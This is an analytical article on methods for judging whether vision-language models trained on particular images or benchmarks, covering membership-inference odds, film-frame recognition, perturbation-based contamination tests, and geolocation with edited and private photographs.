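On matched COCO images, catching 10% of the members at a false-positive rate of 5% would be a good result. A positive from such a test doubles the odds that the image was in the training data. If the probability was 50% before the test, the odds rise from 1:1 to 2:1, which is a probability of 67%. If it was only 1%, it rises to about 2%.

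Suppose 100 of 10,000 photographs were in the training set. The test would flag 10 of those 100 and 495 of the other 9,900, so only 10 of the 505 flagged photographs, or 2%, would be from the training set.

The table applies the same calculation to other results. The last two rows are valid only if the rates from the unmatched Flickr test hold elsewhere, which is doubtful.

| Test | Members flagged | Non-members flagged | A probability of 50% becomes | A probability of 1% becomes |
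|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good result on matched COCO images | 10% | 5% | 67% | 2.0% |
| Best result of Miyamoto and colleagues | 7.8% | 5% | 61% | 1.6% |
| Li and colleagues, strict threshold | 33.7% | 5% | 87% | 6.4% |
| Li and colleagues, recommended threshold | 90.3% | 51% | 64% | 1.8% |

A negative result is even weaker evidence. The first test leaves 90% of members and 95% of non-members unflagged, so a negative result lowers a 50% probability of membership only to about 49%.

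Before any test, the probability that a picture was in the training data may be high if it has circulated on the web for years. For Piper's beach photograph, it was very low, because a copy would have had to reach OpenAI without being published. If the probability was one in a thousand, a positive result from the first test would raise it to about one in five hundred.

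## Whether recognising an image shows that the model was trained on it

Membership tests rely on slight differences in a model's confidence. Another approach is to ask a question the model could hardly answer without having trained on the relevant data. *DIS-CO* (Duarte, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) did this with films, showing VLMs single frames and asking for the title. If a model can name a film from a frame of an empty corridor, it seems natural to conclude that it trained on that film.

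### The argument and the test

The conclusion depends on three premises:

1. A model that has to write the title itself, rather than pick it from a list, will rarely be right by luck.
2. An ordinary frame contains few clues to the title, so general knowledge is not enough.
3. Films released after the training cutoff show how often a model succeeds without having trained on the film.

If a model names an older film much more often than it names the new ones, it probably trained on the older film.

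To test this, Duarte and colleagues built MovieTection, a set of 14,000 frames from 100 films. Some of the films came out before the models' training cutoffs, so the developers may have trained on them. The others came out later and serve as the baseline. The researchers also sorted the frames by difficulty into main frames, which show subjects such as the leading characters, and neutral frames, which show subjects such as scenery and are harder to identify.

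A small VLM, Qwen2-VL 7B, wrote a caption for each frame. The researchers then asked the tested model for the film's title in two separate queries, one with the frame and one with only the caption. A stricter version of the test discards any frame that the model could identify from the caption alone. According to the *DIS-CO* project page, the model may have drawn such answers from public text, such as collections of subtitles.

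The success rate was nearly 90% for *Frozen* and under 2% for a film released after the cutoff. The table shows the results for neutral frames from the older films.

| Model | Caption only | Frame, multiple choice | Frame, free answer | Frame, free answer, after discarding frames identified from the caption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.8% | 72.1% | 33.8% | 22.6% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 7.9% | 55.0% | 20.9% | 15.2% |
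| Llama 3.2 90B | 7.8% | 54.0% | 17.6% | 13.4% |
| Qwen2-VL 72B | 7.5% | 61.7% | 17.6% | 12.2% |

If the premises hold, a correct identification is much stronger evidence of training than a membership score. Suppose a model names 34% of neutral frames from films it trained on and 2% of neutral frames from other films. One correct answer multiplies the odds that it trained on the film by 17, which raises a probability of 50% to 94%. A good membership test on matched images only doubled the odds. But if trailers and posters alone enabled the model to name 10% of frames from films it had not trained on, the same answer would multiply the odds by 3.4 and raise the probability only to 77%.

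### Luck and favourite answers

Duarte and colleagues preferred free answers to multiple choice because a model can guess from a short list or rule out the titles that don't fit. Models scored far higher when they could choose from a list, but they also picked the right title for many frames from films released after the cutoff. They hardly ever named those newer films when answering freely.

A model can guess a film's title far more often than the near-zero rate of random guessing without recognising the frame. For example, a model that answered "*Frozen*" for every animated picture with snow in it would do very well on *Frozen*. The newer films do not control for this, because a model is unlikely to default to a title that rarely appeared in its training data. Discarding frames whose film can be identified from the caption helps, since a caption about a snowy cartoon castle would prompt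 the same guess.

A more direct check would be to count how often the model gives a particular title for frames from other films. If it names *Frozen* for 90% of the frames from *Frozen* and for almost none from similar films, a favourite answer can't explain its success. AIMS, a Stanford lab, offers four models' individual responses to the frames and captions on its page *DIS-CO (MovieTection)*, 28,000 items in all. With these, a researcher can see whether a model's correct answers are spread across a film or come from a few distinctive shots. Detecting favourite answers would also require the text of the wrong guesses.

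### Clues that a caption leaves out

A frame can contain many clues to which film it comes from. A model that recognises an actor and has learned her filmography has only a few dozen titles to choose from, and the costumes may narrow them to one or two. In animation, the drawing style often indicates the studio. The model could have learned all this from publicity photographs and other films.

Duarte and colleagues have two answers to this objection. Neutral frames contain fewer such clues, and the caption test removes frames whose content reveals the film. The caption test cut GPT-4o's success rate by a third and the other models' rates by roughly a quarter to a third.

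But the caption test only rules out clues that appear in the caption. The caption "A woman in a red coat waits at a station" leaves out her face, the film grain and the colour of the light. If the model identifies the film from the frame but not from this caption, it may have remembered the shot, or it may have recognised the actress. The last column of the table therefore includes some successes that come from general knowledge. The test may also discard frames that the model had memorised, because a famous scene is easy to identify from a description too.

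Yin and colleagues use a stricter filter in their membership test, which hides an object in a picture and asks the model to choose what was there. They have a language model judge, from a written description of the scene, how plausible each answer is, and keep only the questions whose wrong answers are about as plausible as the right one. For an object on a table, the options might be a cup, a plate and a bowl, because general knowledge doesn't favour any of them. A film test could similarly offer only titles with the same lead actor, studio and decade. However, Yin and colleagues' filter also relies on a written description, so it can miss the same kinds of visual clue as a caption.

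### Newer films as a baseline

The weakest part of the argument is its baseline, which uses newer films that the developer couldn't have trained on. By the time a model trains, an older film has usually accumulated years of trailers, posters, reviews and fan pages, and a newer film has not. Newer films therefore can't be used to estimate how often a model would recognise an older film after training only on its publicity.

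Some authors sued OpenAI and cited ChatGPT's ability to summarise their books as evidence that it had trained on them. Zhang and colleagues point out that a model could write such a summary after training only on other texts about the book, such as its Wikipedia page. Recognising a film frame is harder to explain this way, because a plot summary doesn't show what a corridor looks like. However, the model could have trained on trailers or stills that do show it.

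According to the *DIS-CO* project page, models did better on films with higher box-office takings and better IMDb ratings. The researchers suggest that developers are more likely to have trained on popular films. That may be true, but popular films also have more trailers, stills and memes, so the same pattern would appear if the models had learned from these alone. Duarte and colleagues also report that DIS-CO's average AUC was nearly double that of the best earlier method on models whose token probabilities are available. This comparison has the same weakness, because the AUC measures how well a method separates older films from newer ones, whatever the reason for the difference.

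One of the checks by Duarte and colleagues does support the baseline. They found that GPT-4o knew the names of some films released after its cutoff, presumably because studios announce films long before they finish them. Models still hardly ever named the newer films from their frames, so knowing that a film exists is evidently not enough to recognise it.

The baseline goes out of date quickly. When the researchers tried a newer version of Gemini, its success rate on the baseline films rose, reaching 69% for one film. The newer model may have trained on that film or only on clips and publicity, and its score is consistent with either. All the films in MovieTection were out by early 2025, but OpenAI was still collecting data for GPT-6 Astra in 2026, so anyone testing a current model would need new baseline films.

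Testing more frames from the same film would not solve the problem either. If publicity has made the film recognisable, it has probably made many of its frames recognisable, so a hundred correct answers about one film are much weaker evidence than a hundred independent observations.

### Exposure to the film and exposure to the frame

Even a sound baseline would only show that the model had been exposed to the film. A two-hour film at 24 frames per second has 172,800 frames, and a trailer of two and a half minutes has 3,600, about 2% as many. A model trained on the trailer could learn the faces, sets and colours, and generalise from them to recognise frames that the trailer does not contain.

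A model that can identify a film from nearly all its frames, including dull ones that wouldn't appear in a trailer, was probably trained on a substantial amount of material from it. But we can't tell from the success rate how much, or whether any particular frame was included. Rezaei and Liu found the same limit in membership tests. It matters more to the owner of a single photograph than to a film's copyright owner, since trailers are also protected.

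The model must also have learned to connect the pictures with the title. If a developer trained a model on every frame of a film without its name, DIS-CO might not detect the film. The researchers showed something close to this by fine-tuning a model on about 600 frames of a film with the label "Copyrighted Content" in place of the title. The model no longer identified the film, although it had trained on more of it than before. A model's failure to name a film is therefore poor evidence that the film was left out of its training data.

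Zhu, Tang and colleagues (2026) tried to measure this connection between picture and text directly in *Revealing Training Data Exposure in Vision–Language Large Models via Parameter Gradients*. Their method, GradAudit, computes how training on a picture and its caption would change the model's weights, then compares that change with those for pairs the model is known to have trained on. In a test with COCO photographs, it achieved an AUC of 85.5% at distinguishing genuine training pairs from the same pictures with shuffled captions. The model had trained on every picture and caption in both groups, so only the pairing differed.

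Shuffled captions don't match their images, so a model might respond differently to them even if it had memorised nothing. This mismatch seems to explain a small part of the result, because GradAudit separated correct pairs that the model had never trained on from shuffled pairs with an AUC of only 61.0%.

The researchers then applied GradAudit to 810 captioned frames from Studio Ghibli's animated films. It estimated that 88% of them had been in Qwen2-VL's training set, compared with 51% and 43% for two older methods. For LLaVA-Med, a medical model built on a general one, GradAudit's estimate was 91%, and the older methods' were 31% and 24%. The researchers conclude that the older methods underestimate the use of copyrighted material, but nobody outside the companies knows the true figures, so GradAudit may be overestimating it. In the controlled tests, its AUC for LLaVA-Med was only 66%.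 It also needs access to the model's weights, so it can't be used on most commercial models.

### Why a title has to be learned and a location may not

Recognising a film is evidence that the model was trained on it because a title is an arbitrary label. Terry Gilliam's film *Brazil* is not set in Brazil, and nobody could work out its name from its ducts and offices. Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, distinguish arbitrary facts, which a model can't determine from the rest of its training data, from systematic ones such as the results of arithmetic. Birthdays are arbitrary facts. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) notes that models seldom get Einstein's birthday wrong, because so many texts mention it, but a model can't work out the birthday of someone its training data never mention.

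For arbitrary labels, we can estimate how often a model will be unable to work out the answer. The paper uses a method that goes back to Alan Turing. The share of a sample that consists of items seen only once is a good estimate of the chance that the next item will be new. Suppose a training set contains 1,000 captioned frames drawn at random from the world's films, and 50 of them are the only frame from their film. About 5% of further frames would then come from films missing from the training set. The model could name those films only by luck or from what it had learned elsewhere.

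A model can work out roughly where a photograph was taken without having trained on any picture of that place. Climate, plants, road markings and roof styles vary across the world in regular ways, so the model can use them to estimate the location. The name of the nearest village is arbitrary, but maps and guidebooks link names to positions, so the model can then get the name from text.

Some of this also happens with films. GPT-4o named 12.8% of the neutral frames from a description alone (the caption-only column in the table), which gives a rough idea of how much. A model could probably identify a much larger share of photographs of places from general knowledge, at least if it only has to name the right region.

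A film title is either right or wrong, but an answer about a location can be 1 km off or 1,000 km off, so precision matters more for places. o3 placed the empty plain on the Texas border in a region of about 300 by 100 miles, which the grass and flat land could suggest. Someone who knew only the region and picked a point in it at random would land within a mile of the camera about once in 9,500 tries. If a model repeatedly came that close, either the visible clues would have to be much richer than they look, or the model must have trained on pictures of those spots.

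### A rule, and four cases

A useful rule is to imagine someone who knows everything in the training set except the material that connects this particular thing's appearance with its name or position. If that person could only guess, a model that is reliably right must have been trained on such material. A correct identification is only weak evidence of this if the person could work out the answer from everything else.

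A private person's face may suggest an age and perhaps a region, but not a name. *Does CLIP Know My Face?* (Hintersdorf, Struppek and colleagues, 2022) used this to test whether CLIP had trained on pictures of a particular person. The test showed CLIP several photographs of the person and let it choose from a wide range of names. A correct choice counted as a sign of training, and the test was very accurate in the paper's experiments. The inference is reasonable provided that the photographs contain no name badge and the names on the list are equally plausible. If only one name fits the person's apparent background, the model could choose it for every photograph without having seen the person before. A correct choice also doesn't show that the model trained on the photographs used in the test, because it could have learned the name from another picture, such as a tagged one on a friend's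 page.

Alexander's photograph from Nepal shows the flag of an imaginary country. To name that country, o3 would almost certainly have needed prior exposure to the flag or a description of it, because the name can't be inferred from the colours. When o3 named Kala Pattar, it had real clues from the rocks. A model might still infer the region of an unfamiliar flag from its design, since an off-centre cross suggests a Nordic country. It could also identify a simple flag from a written description in its training data, so a correct answer doesn't prove that it trained on a picture of the flag.

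If a logo contains the company's name, the model only has to read it. If the logo depicts the name, as a picture of a shell does for Shell, the model can make a good guess. The name is as arbitrary as a film title only when the logo is an abstract symbol. To test whether the model was trained on a logo, a researcher would have to remove the lettering and use symbols unrelated to the name.

**A hillside.** Under the rule, the strength of the evidence depends on how precisely the model identifies the place. Vegetation and rock may be enough to identify the country or the mountain range, so naming either correctly is weak evidence of exposure to the hillside. Naming the exact slope is stronger evidence, unless the picture also shows a distinctive ridge or a bend in a road that the model could match with a description. Even without such a feature, the model could have learned the answer from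 any visitor's captioned photograph. Reliably naming the exact slope would be evidence of training on the owner's photograph only if nobody else had photographed or described the slope. If the owner had also never published the photograph, a side channel would be a more likely explanation than training.

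## Altering the image to expose memorised answers

Suppose a model was trained on a photograph of a road, together with the question "What is the speed limit on this road?" and the answer 35. If it now answers 35, it may have read the sign or repeated the answer it learned. An evaluator can test this by editing the photograph so that the sign shows 45. The model will then answer 45 if it reads the sign, or 35 if it repeats the answer from training.

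Altering an image to expose a memorised answer is a perturbation test. The altered question must be no harder than the original. Otherwise a model might fail because a new sign in the image is blurred, for example, rather than because it memorised the original answer.

### Changing the correct answer

Park, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Contamination Detection for VLMs Using Multi-Modal Semantic Perturbations*, turned this idea into a general procedure. They call it semantic perturbation because it changes what the picture shows, not just its pixels. They applied it to two sets of multiple-choice questions about pictures, MMStar and RealWorldQA. The speed-limit question comes from RealWorldQA and offers 25, 35 and 45. The procedure has four steps:

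1. Choose a new answer at random from the wrong options. For the road sign, this was 45.
2. Give GPT-4o the picture, the question, the old answer and the new one, and ask for a detailed caption of a picture in which the new answer would be right. When the researchers left out the old answer, the resulting pictures more often lacked something that the question needed.
3. Extract the outlines of the original picture and have an image generator draw a new picture that follows both the outlines and the caption. The road scene keeps its layout, but the sign now shows 45.
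4. Discard any picture for which more than one answer could be right, or none.

The researchers did the last step by hand and kept 440 of RealWorldQA's 765 pictures. When they used o3 for that step instead, it kept 294, of which 253 were also among the 440.

### How contaminated models scored

Park and colleagues checked the procedure on models they knew had trained on the test questions. They made these by fine-tuning two small open VLMs, LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen2-VL, on the pictures, questions and answers for one, two or three passes. Some versions used LoRA, which trains a small number of added weights and leaves the original ones fixed. In the table of MMStar results, "clean" means the model before this extra training, and the last column shows the results of a rival check, described below.

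| Model | Original pictures | Altered pictures | Original pictures, options rotated |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5, clean | 37.78% | 69.29% | 26.06% |
| LLaVA-1.5, three passes with LoRA | 54.34% | 38.18% | 55.56% |
| LLaVA-1.5, three passes with standard fine-tuning | 50.71% | 36.97% | 22.02% |
| Qwen2-VL, clean | 62.02% | 78.18% | 55.96% |
| Qwen2-VL, three passes with standard fine-tuning | 98.99% | 55.96% | 92.73% |

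(The paper's appendix gives the last model's first two scores for training on a mixture of six benchmarks, and 97.17% and 49.09% for training on MMStar alone. The pattern is the same.)

The rule flags a model that scores lower on the altered pictures than on the originals. On both benchmarks, it flagged every contaminated version and neither clean model.

The clean models improved because the image generator often made the important detail larger and clearer. In one road scene, a small, barely legible traffic sign became easy to read. The contaminated models failed on questions that were easier than the originals, so difficulty can't explain their lower scores. But the easier pictures make the test less sensitive, because it flags a model only if memorisation lowers its score by more than the clearer pictures raise it.

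The drop might also have come from flaws in the generated pictures. Park and colleagues checked this with NaturalBench, which contains pairs of real photographs that call for different answers. They trained LLaVA-1.5 on one photograph from each pair and tested it on the other. Without this training, the model scored about 66% on both halves. After three passes over the training photographs, one version scored 98.63% on them and 52.68% on their partners, so the drop does not depend on generated images.

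Repeated training on a small set of questions might also have damaged the models' general ability, which accuracy alone can't rule out. It would help to know how many of the wrong answers were the old ones, since a damaged model would make all kinds of mistakes, while one that had memorised the answers would keep giving the old answer, 35.

### Why other checks missed contaminated models

Park and colleagues ran several older checks on the same models. Most of these checks leave the correct answer unchanged, so a memorised answer still counts as correct.

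The text-only check asks questions that require a picture, but leaves the picture out. A model that still answers correctly may have memorised the answers. Without pictures, clean LLaVA-1.5 scored 19.39% on MMStar and the LoRA version scored 30.51%, which is a warning sign. But the version with standard fine-tuning scored only 8.69%, so the check missed it. That model may have learned to associate its answers with the picture and question together, so the question alone did not trigger them.

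A high text-only score is also hard to interpret. The Decoder reports on a Stanford University study in which models such as GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro kept 70–80% of their performance on common image benchmarks with no images at all. Memorised answers could explain this, but so could questions that are easy to guess. Park and colleagues compare each model's score with that of a clean version of the same model, but outsiders don't have clean versions of commercial models.

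Another check rotates the answer options and counts a question as correct only if the model is right in every order. This catches a model that has memorised the answer's letter, such as B, but not one that has memorised its text, such as "35". On MMStar, the LoRA version of LLaVA-1.5 scored slightly higher with rotation than without, while the clean model lost nearly 12 points, so an auditor looking for a drop would have suspected the clean model.

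A third check makes the question easier by replacing the wrong options with correct answers to unrelated questions. For the road sign, the options might be "35", "a school bus" and "two people". A model that understands the question should improve, so one that doesn't improve may be relying on memory. But all six contaminated versions of LLaVA-1.5 improved on MMStar, so the check failed to detect any of them.

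One test for memorisation is to mask part of the picture and see whether accuracy falls. A clean model may also do worse, because the mask can cover the evidence it needs. Park and colleagues judged that masking failed all three of their requirements for a check: that it need no clean model for comparison, work for different training methods and give a stronger signal when contamination is heavier.

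### Light contamination and single questions

In these experiments, the models trained on each picture with its question and answer up to three times, at the end of training. A holiday photograph from the web is more likely to appear in training once, early on, with a caption that may not name the place.

Park and colleagues came closer to this in one experiment, where they mixed RealWorldQA into LLaVA-1.5's usual 665,000 training examples and trained for a single pass. The model scored 51.82% on the original pictures and 50.00% on the altered ones. The rule flags this model, but the difference is only 8 questions out of 440, which could be chance. The clean model gained about 4 points on the altered pictures, so there may have been a slight effect. But training on the test had not raised the score on the original pictures, which suggests there was little memorisation to find.

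The signal was also weaker when models answered in their own words, as they do when someone asks where a photograph was taken. In a picture-description test, the rule missed three of the four versions trained for one pass, and the largest drop after three passes was 4.43 points. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 3–4 points higher on RealWorldQA's altered pictures than on the originals. This is evidence against heavy contamination, but the test could have missed light contamination.

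The filtering is another limit, because only about a third of MMStar's 1,500 questions remained after it. (The number is 478 in the paper's text but 495 in a table, and 495 fits the percentages better.) Clean models scored 2–5 points higher on the remaining questions than on the full set, so those questions were probably slightly easier.

The method is much better at judging a whole dataset than a single question. Park and colleagues note that it can also be used on single items, where a right answer to the original picture and a wrong answer to the altered one is suspicious. If the two results were independent, clean LLaVA-1.5 would show this pattern on about 12% of the MMStar questions and the LoRA version on about 34%. Seeing the pattern once would roughly triple the odds that the model was contaminated. That is slightly better than a good membership test on matched images, but the estimate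 assumes that the model trained on the question three times.

### Familiar things with something changed

A model can also give the answer that fits the original picture without having trained on that picture. Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Language Models are Biased*, altered pictures of well-known things and asked models to count. For example, they added a fifth leg to a puma and a fourth stripe to the Adidas logo, and took single pieces off chessboards. The five models, which included o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, answered every question about the unaltered versions correctly. On the altered ones, their average accuracy was 17.05%, and 75.70% of their answers fitted the familiar version. On animals with an extra leg, they were right 2.12% of the time.

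The researchers had an image generator make the pictures for the test, so the models cannot have memorised these particular animals and must have relied on the general knowledge that pumas have four legs. Similarly, a model might answer 35 for a repainted road sign because 35 is a common speed limit, not because it had trained on photographs of that road.

The expectation can also come from the picture. Vo and colleagues drew grids of dots or tally marks in which one cell broke the pattern, and asked models how many marks that cell contained. Although the grids were new, 43.45% of the answers matched the pattern of the surrounding cells rather than the number of marks actually in the cell.

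To find where the error arises, they looked inside a small VLM, LLaVA-OneVision. A simple classifier using only the output of its vision encoder could distinguish four-legged from five-legged animals 95.26% of the time. The full model was right 49.71% of the time, no better than guessing, and answered "four" for almost every five-legged animal. The encoder's output contained the information about the extra leg, but that information did not determine the model's answer. *When Words Speak Louder than Images* (2026) reports a related result for captions. Captions that strongly suggested one answer made models' final decisions less accurate, even when the models had correctly answered questions about the visual evidence. Milder wording of the same content could change the decision.

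The backgrounds contribute to the effect. When Vo and colleagues removed them, average accuracy rose to 38.14% and the share of familiar answers fell to 35.12%. Some of the remaining errors may reflect poor counting. Three models trained specifically to count, two of them small, averaged 36.02% accuracy with the backgrounds in place.

Later models have done better on some of these tasks. Vo and colleagues also tested GPT-5, which scored 30.72% overall, with 84.72% on chess pieces but 4.76% on legs. Grok-4 scored 17.71% overall. *Seeing What Is Actually There* (Sun, Tu and colleagues, 2026) used a different set of altered pictures. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 78.3% on the originals to 46.7% on the altered versions, and Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 70.7% to 46.6%. The prompts drew attention to the usual fact before each question, which steers models towards the familiar answer. Close-ups of the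 altered part helped both models, but did little for several open models or made them worse.

Batra (2025) informally tested Google's model in *Testing Gemini 3 Pro* and found that it was right about all four of his altered drawings, including a cat with six legs. The drawings were few and crude, and they hardly resemble photographs, but the result is a reason not to assume that the failure rates from 2025 apply to newer models.

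### Mirroring, cropping and masking a photograph of a place

Editing a photograph can change which place the visible evidence points to, but not where the photograph was taken. The test is whether the model's answer follows the edited evidence. This differs from asking what speed limit a sign shows, where repainting the sign changes the correct answer.

Mirroring the picture, as Alexander did, is a weak test because developers often train on mirrored copies. A wrong answer would also be ambiguous, since mirroring reverses any writing and moves traffic to the other side of the road, which could mislead a model working out the location from clues.

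Cropping and masking give ambiguous results here, as they do in the benchmark tests. If a model no longer recognises a street after someone covers a shop sign, the sign may have triggered a memory, or the model may have been using the text to work out the location. *From Pixels to Places* (2025) found that models' performance on street pictures from around the world depended heavily on visible text. Text mattered less in a single-country collection that had many pictures of indoor scenes and of chain shops, whose names reveal little about the city.

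A control can at least show whether the content under the mask matters. *What Does CLIP Learn for Regional Geolocalization?* (2026) removes text, vehicles, vegetation or sky from images, and compares each result with the result of removing a random area with the same number of pixels. The paper interprets the difference as sensitivity to its particular edits, and doesn't claim that it shows what caused the original answer.

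Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *HoloGeo*, compare a model's answers to the whole photograph, the photograph with its landmark hidden, and the landmark alone. They first find the place that the model names from the landmark alone, and then compute

influence of the landmark = log P(that place, given the whole photograph) − log P(that place, given the photograph with the landmark hidden)

One of their examples is the copy of the Eiffel Tower in Las Vegas. Suppose a model gives Paris a probability of 80% for the whole photograph and 20% when the tower is hidden. The tower's influence is log 0.8 − log 0.2, or about 1.4, and a value of 0 would mean the tower made no difference. The model makes the same kind of mistake as with the five-legged puma, because it names the place where such a tower usually stands and neglects the rest of the scene. Zhou and colleagues collected 3,000 photographs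 whose landmarks misled a VLM in this way. Most of the models they tested named the right city for fewer than 20% of the photographs.

### Replacing one cue

Replacing a detail can reveal more than masking it, because the replacement points to a different place. The best figures come from *GeoCloak* (Xu, Dong and colleagues, 2026), which describes a tool for protecting privacy. o3 listed the details that might reveal where a photograph was taken. A program selected one of them, and an image editor removed it, replaced it or added a misleading detail. The table shows how often o3 still named the right city for 172 photographs of the kind people post on social media.

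| Edit | Right city |
|---|---|
| None | 28.64% |
| Detail covered with a white patch | 25.41% |
| Detail blurred | 23.96% |
| Detail removed and the gap filled in | 22.13% |
| Detail replaced | 15.39% |
| Misleading detail added | 13.24% |

Hiding the detail had a fairly small effect, probably because o3 could use the rest of the picture. In one example, a model placed a shopping street in Columbus, Ohio, partly because of a Tiffany shopfront. It gave the same answer when the researchers removed the shopfront. When they added a plaque naming a plaza after the Cuban writer José Martí, its answer changed to Coral Gables, Florida.

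Some of the loss might come from the editing itself. Xu and colleagues compared ways of choosing which detail to edit, and in each case used whichever of the three edits (removing, replacing or adding) moved o3's answer furthest. Accuracy fell to 9.35% with their top-ranked detail, 16.31% with a random one and 20.63% with the lowest-ranked one. Editing even an apparently unimportant detail can therefore change the answer, so a test needs a control edit. The researchers gave most of the weight in their ranking to small size, to leave the picture largely intact, so the top-ranked detail was not necessarily the most informative one.

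### A test for a single photograph

Nobody appears to have used these methods to find out whether a model memorised one particular photograph of a place, but they can be combined into a test. Take an invented example. A photograph shows a hillside in northern Portugal with a chapel, a road sign that names no place, and a jagged ridge. A model names the exact village. The tester removes the metadata, switches off memory and web search, and starts a new conversation for every question. The test uses these versions of the picture:

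1. **Original.** The tester saves it in the same format and size as the edited versions.
2. **Control edit.** The image editor changes something that gives no clue to the location, such as the colour of a walker's jacket.
3. **Removal.** The editor removes the chapel, the sign or the ridge, one at a time. For each, another version loses an equally large area elsewhere.
4. **Replacement.** The editor swaps one clue for its counterpart from another region where the rest of the scene would still be plausible. A Spanish road sign would work, since similar hills continue across the border.
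5. **Clue alone.** The tester crops the picture to the chapel.
6. **Full replacement.** An image generator redraws the scene around the original outlines as a hillside in Norway, with Norwegian buildings, signs and plants. Because the shape of the ridge is itself a clue, a second version changes that too.

The tester should make several variants of each edit, in case one has an obvious flaw, and show each variant to the model about 20 times. If the model names the village in 18 of 20 runs with the original and 6 of 20 with an edited version, the drop is unlikely to be due to chance, but a drop from 18 to 15 could easily be.

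| Result | What it suggests | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| The control edit makes the model miss the village | Editing itself disturbs the model | Everything else, until the tester finds a gentler edit |
| Removing the chapel makes the model miss the village, but removing an equal area elsewhere does not | The answer depends on the chapel | Whether the model learned about the chapel from this photograph, another one or a text |
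| No single removal changes the answer | The remaining clues are enough, or the model recognises the picture as a whole | Which of these is true |
| With the Spanish sign, the answer moves to Spain | The model uses the sign and does not rely only on recognising the picture | Whether it had also memorised the picture but gave the sign more weight |
| The model names the village from the chapel alone | It does not need the rest of the photograph | How it learned to connect the chapel with the village |
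| The model names the village in the Norwegian version, even with a different ridge | It has probably memorised this view | Whether it trained on this photograph or a similar one |
| The model places the Norwegian version in Norway | The answer follows the visible evidence | Whether the edit changed too much to trigger a memory |

The last uncertainty is a known weakness of semantic perturbation. Park and colleagues found that a contaminated model could answer both versions of a question correctly when the new picture no longer closely resembled the old one. In their tests, 17 of the 495 altered MMStar pictures and 8 of the 440 altered RealWorldQA pictures had changed that much. Making a photograph of Portugal look like Norway is a larger change than repainting a sign, so the problem would probably be more common here.

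The test provides its strongest evidence of memorisation when the model still names the Portuguese village even though every visible clue points to Norway. The same result would be weaker evidence for a famous place, because a model may answer "Paris" for almost any picture with a tall iron tower. General knowledge would not lead it to favour one small village.

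## Testing with photographs that were never published

No existing model can have trained on a photograph that was taken this morning and shown to nobody, or on a copy of it. Testing with such photographs is the most direct way for outsiders to rule out membership in the training set, and it requires no access to that set or to the model's probabilities. Editing a photograph from the web doesn't rule out membership, because the model may have trained on the original.

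A high score on unpublished pictures does not prove that a model works out locations from visual clues, because other people may have photographed the same places. Some researchers nonetheless treat such a score as proof.

### Three kinds of new photograph

A private photograph is one that its owner has never put online. A post-cutoff photograph is one taken after the model's training cutoff, and it may be public. A held-out region is an area whose pictures the researchers kept out of training. The table shows which levels of exposure each design excludes.

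| Level of exposure | Private photograph | Post-cutoff photograph | Photograph from a held-out region |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same file | Excluded, if no copy reached a developer | Excluded | Excluded |
| Near-duplicate | Excluded, if no copy reached a developer | Excluded | Excluded |
| Same scene | Possible | Possible, unless the scene itself is new | Excluded |
| Same kind of place | Possible | Possible | Possible |
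| Text | Possible | Possible | Possible, unless the researchers removed it too |

The safest photograph to test with is a private one taken after the model's release. With an older private photograph, the evaluator has to trust the owner's memory that no copy ever went online. A date after the release is firmer evidence that the model was not trained on the photograph, but if the photograph is public, the model might find it through a web search during the test.

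Only holding out a region excludes other people's pictures of the same place, and this requires control over training. The AcrossPlace researchers had that control for one stage of training, but not for the earlier stages. A public test set can be held out for one model and not for another. *Where Do Vision-Language Models Fail?* (Bharadwaj, Vashist and colleagues, 2026) tests nine small open VLMs on three public collections. One of them, OpenStreetView-5M, strictly separates its training pictures from its test pictures, but this helps only when developers train on the official training part. All the pictures come from Mapillary, a public site for street-level photographs, so a developer who collected pictures from that site could have both parts. *LocationAgent* (2026) warns that public test sets may inflate scores for this reason.

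Outsiders can imitate a held-out region on a small scale by photographing something that didn't exist at the cutoff, such as a housing estate finished last month. Earlier photographs can't show the houses, but they may show the hills behind them, and the builder may have published drawings. The photographer should therefore leave out the older surroundings and check what was online before the cutoff.

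### One hundred private photographs, or forty-one

Di Gisi, Fenza and colleagues (2026) reported the most detailed test with private pictures in *Benchmarking Multimodal LLMs on Closed-World Image Geolocation*. They collected photographs that they or people they knew had taken in 13 European countries and Mexico. They tested nine models, including five versions of Google's Gemini, on these photographs without metadata, using four prompts. The table shows the results for Gemini 3 Pro.

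| Prompt | Exact place | Within 50 km | Right country |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give only the location | 66% | 78% | 93% |
| The same, plus "Let's think step by step" | 66% | 76% | 95% |
| Write out the reasoning in steps | 63% | 76% | 90% |
| Alternate between observations and inferences | 61% | 76% | 93% |

Gemini 2.5 Pro also reached 66% for the exact place with one of the prompts. The smallest model, Gemma 3 4B, scored between 12% and 22%.

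Di Gisi and colleagues also count an answer as "exact" if it names the right city, so "Copenhagen" could be enough for a photograph of a street in Copenhagen.

The number of photographs is also in doubt. Di Gisi and colleagues say they used 100, but all 108 percentages in their results match a whole number of pictures out of 41. For example, 66% is 27 out of 41, and 95% is 39 out of 41. With 100 pictures, any whole percentage would be possible, so it is extremely unlikely that every result would be one of the 42 values that 41 pictures allow. (The figure of 58% fits only if someone rounded 24/41, or 58.54%, first to 58.5% and then down to 58%.) The researchers mention removing many photographs to protect people's privacy, which might explain the difference, but they give 100 as the size of the dataset they used.

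The main result is less certain with 41 pictures than with 100. A score of 66% has a 95% confidence interval of about 50–78% with 41 pictures, compared with 56–75% with 100.

It also weakens the comparison of prompts. Gemini 3 Pro's best and worst results for the exact place would be only two pictures apart. Di Gisi and colleagues say the "step by step" prompt brought significant gains, citing LLaMA 4 Maverick, which rose from 27% to 32%. That would be a rise from 11 pictures to 13.

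The paper's main claim about memorisation is that using private images "eliminates the risk of unintentional memorization". If the photographs really were private, the model can't have memorised these particular pictures, but it may still have memorised the places in them from other people's pictures.

Several of the paper's examples show places that many visitors photograph, including Porto Timoni, a pair of beaches on Corfu, and Parco Sempione, a large park in Milan. Another shows wooden posts in the sea off the Mexican island of Holbox. In its reasoning, Gemini 2.5 Pro referred to posts "often photographed in this exact spot". A model's explanation is weak evidence of how it reached its answer, but if people do often photograph those posts, Gemini may well have trained on some of the pictures.

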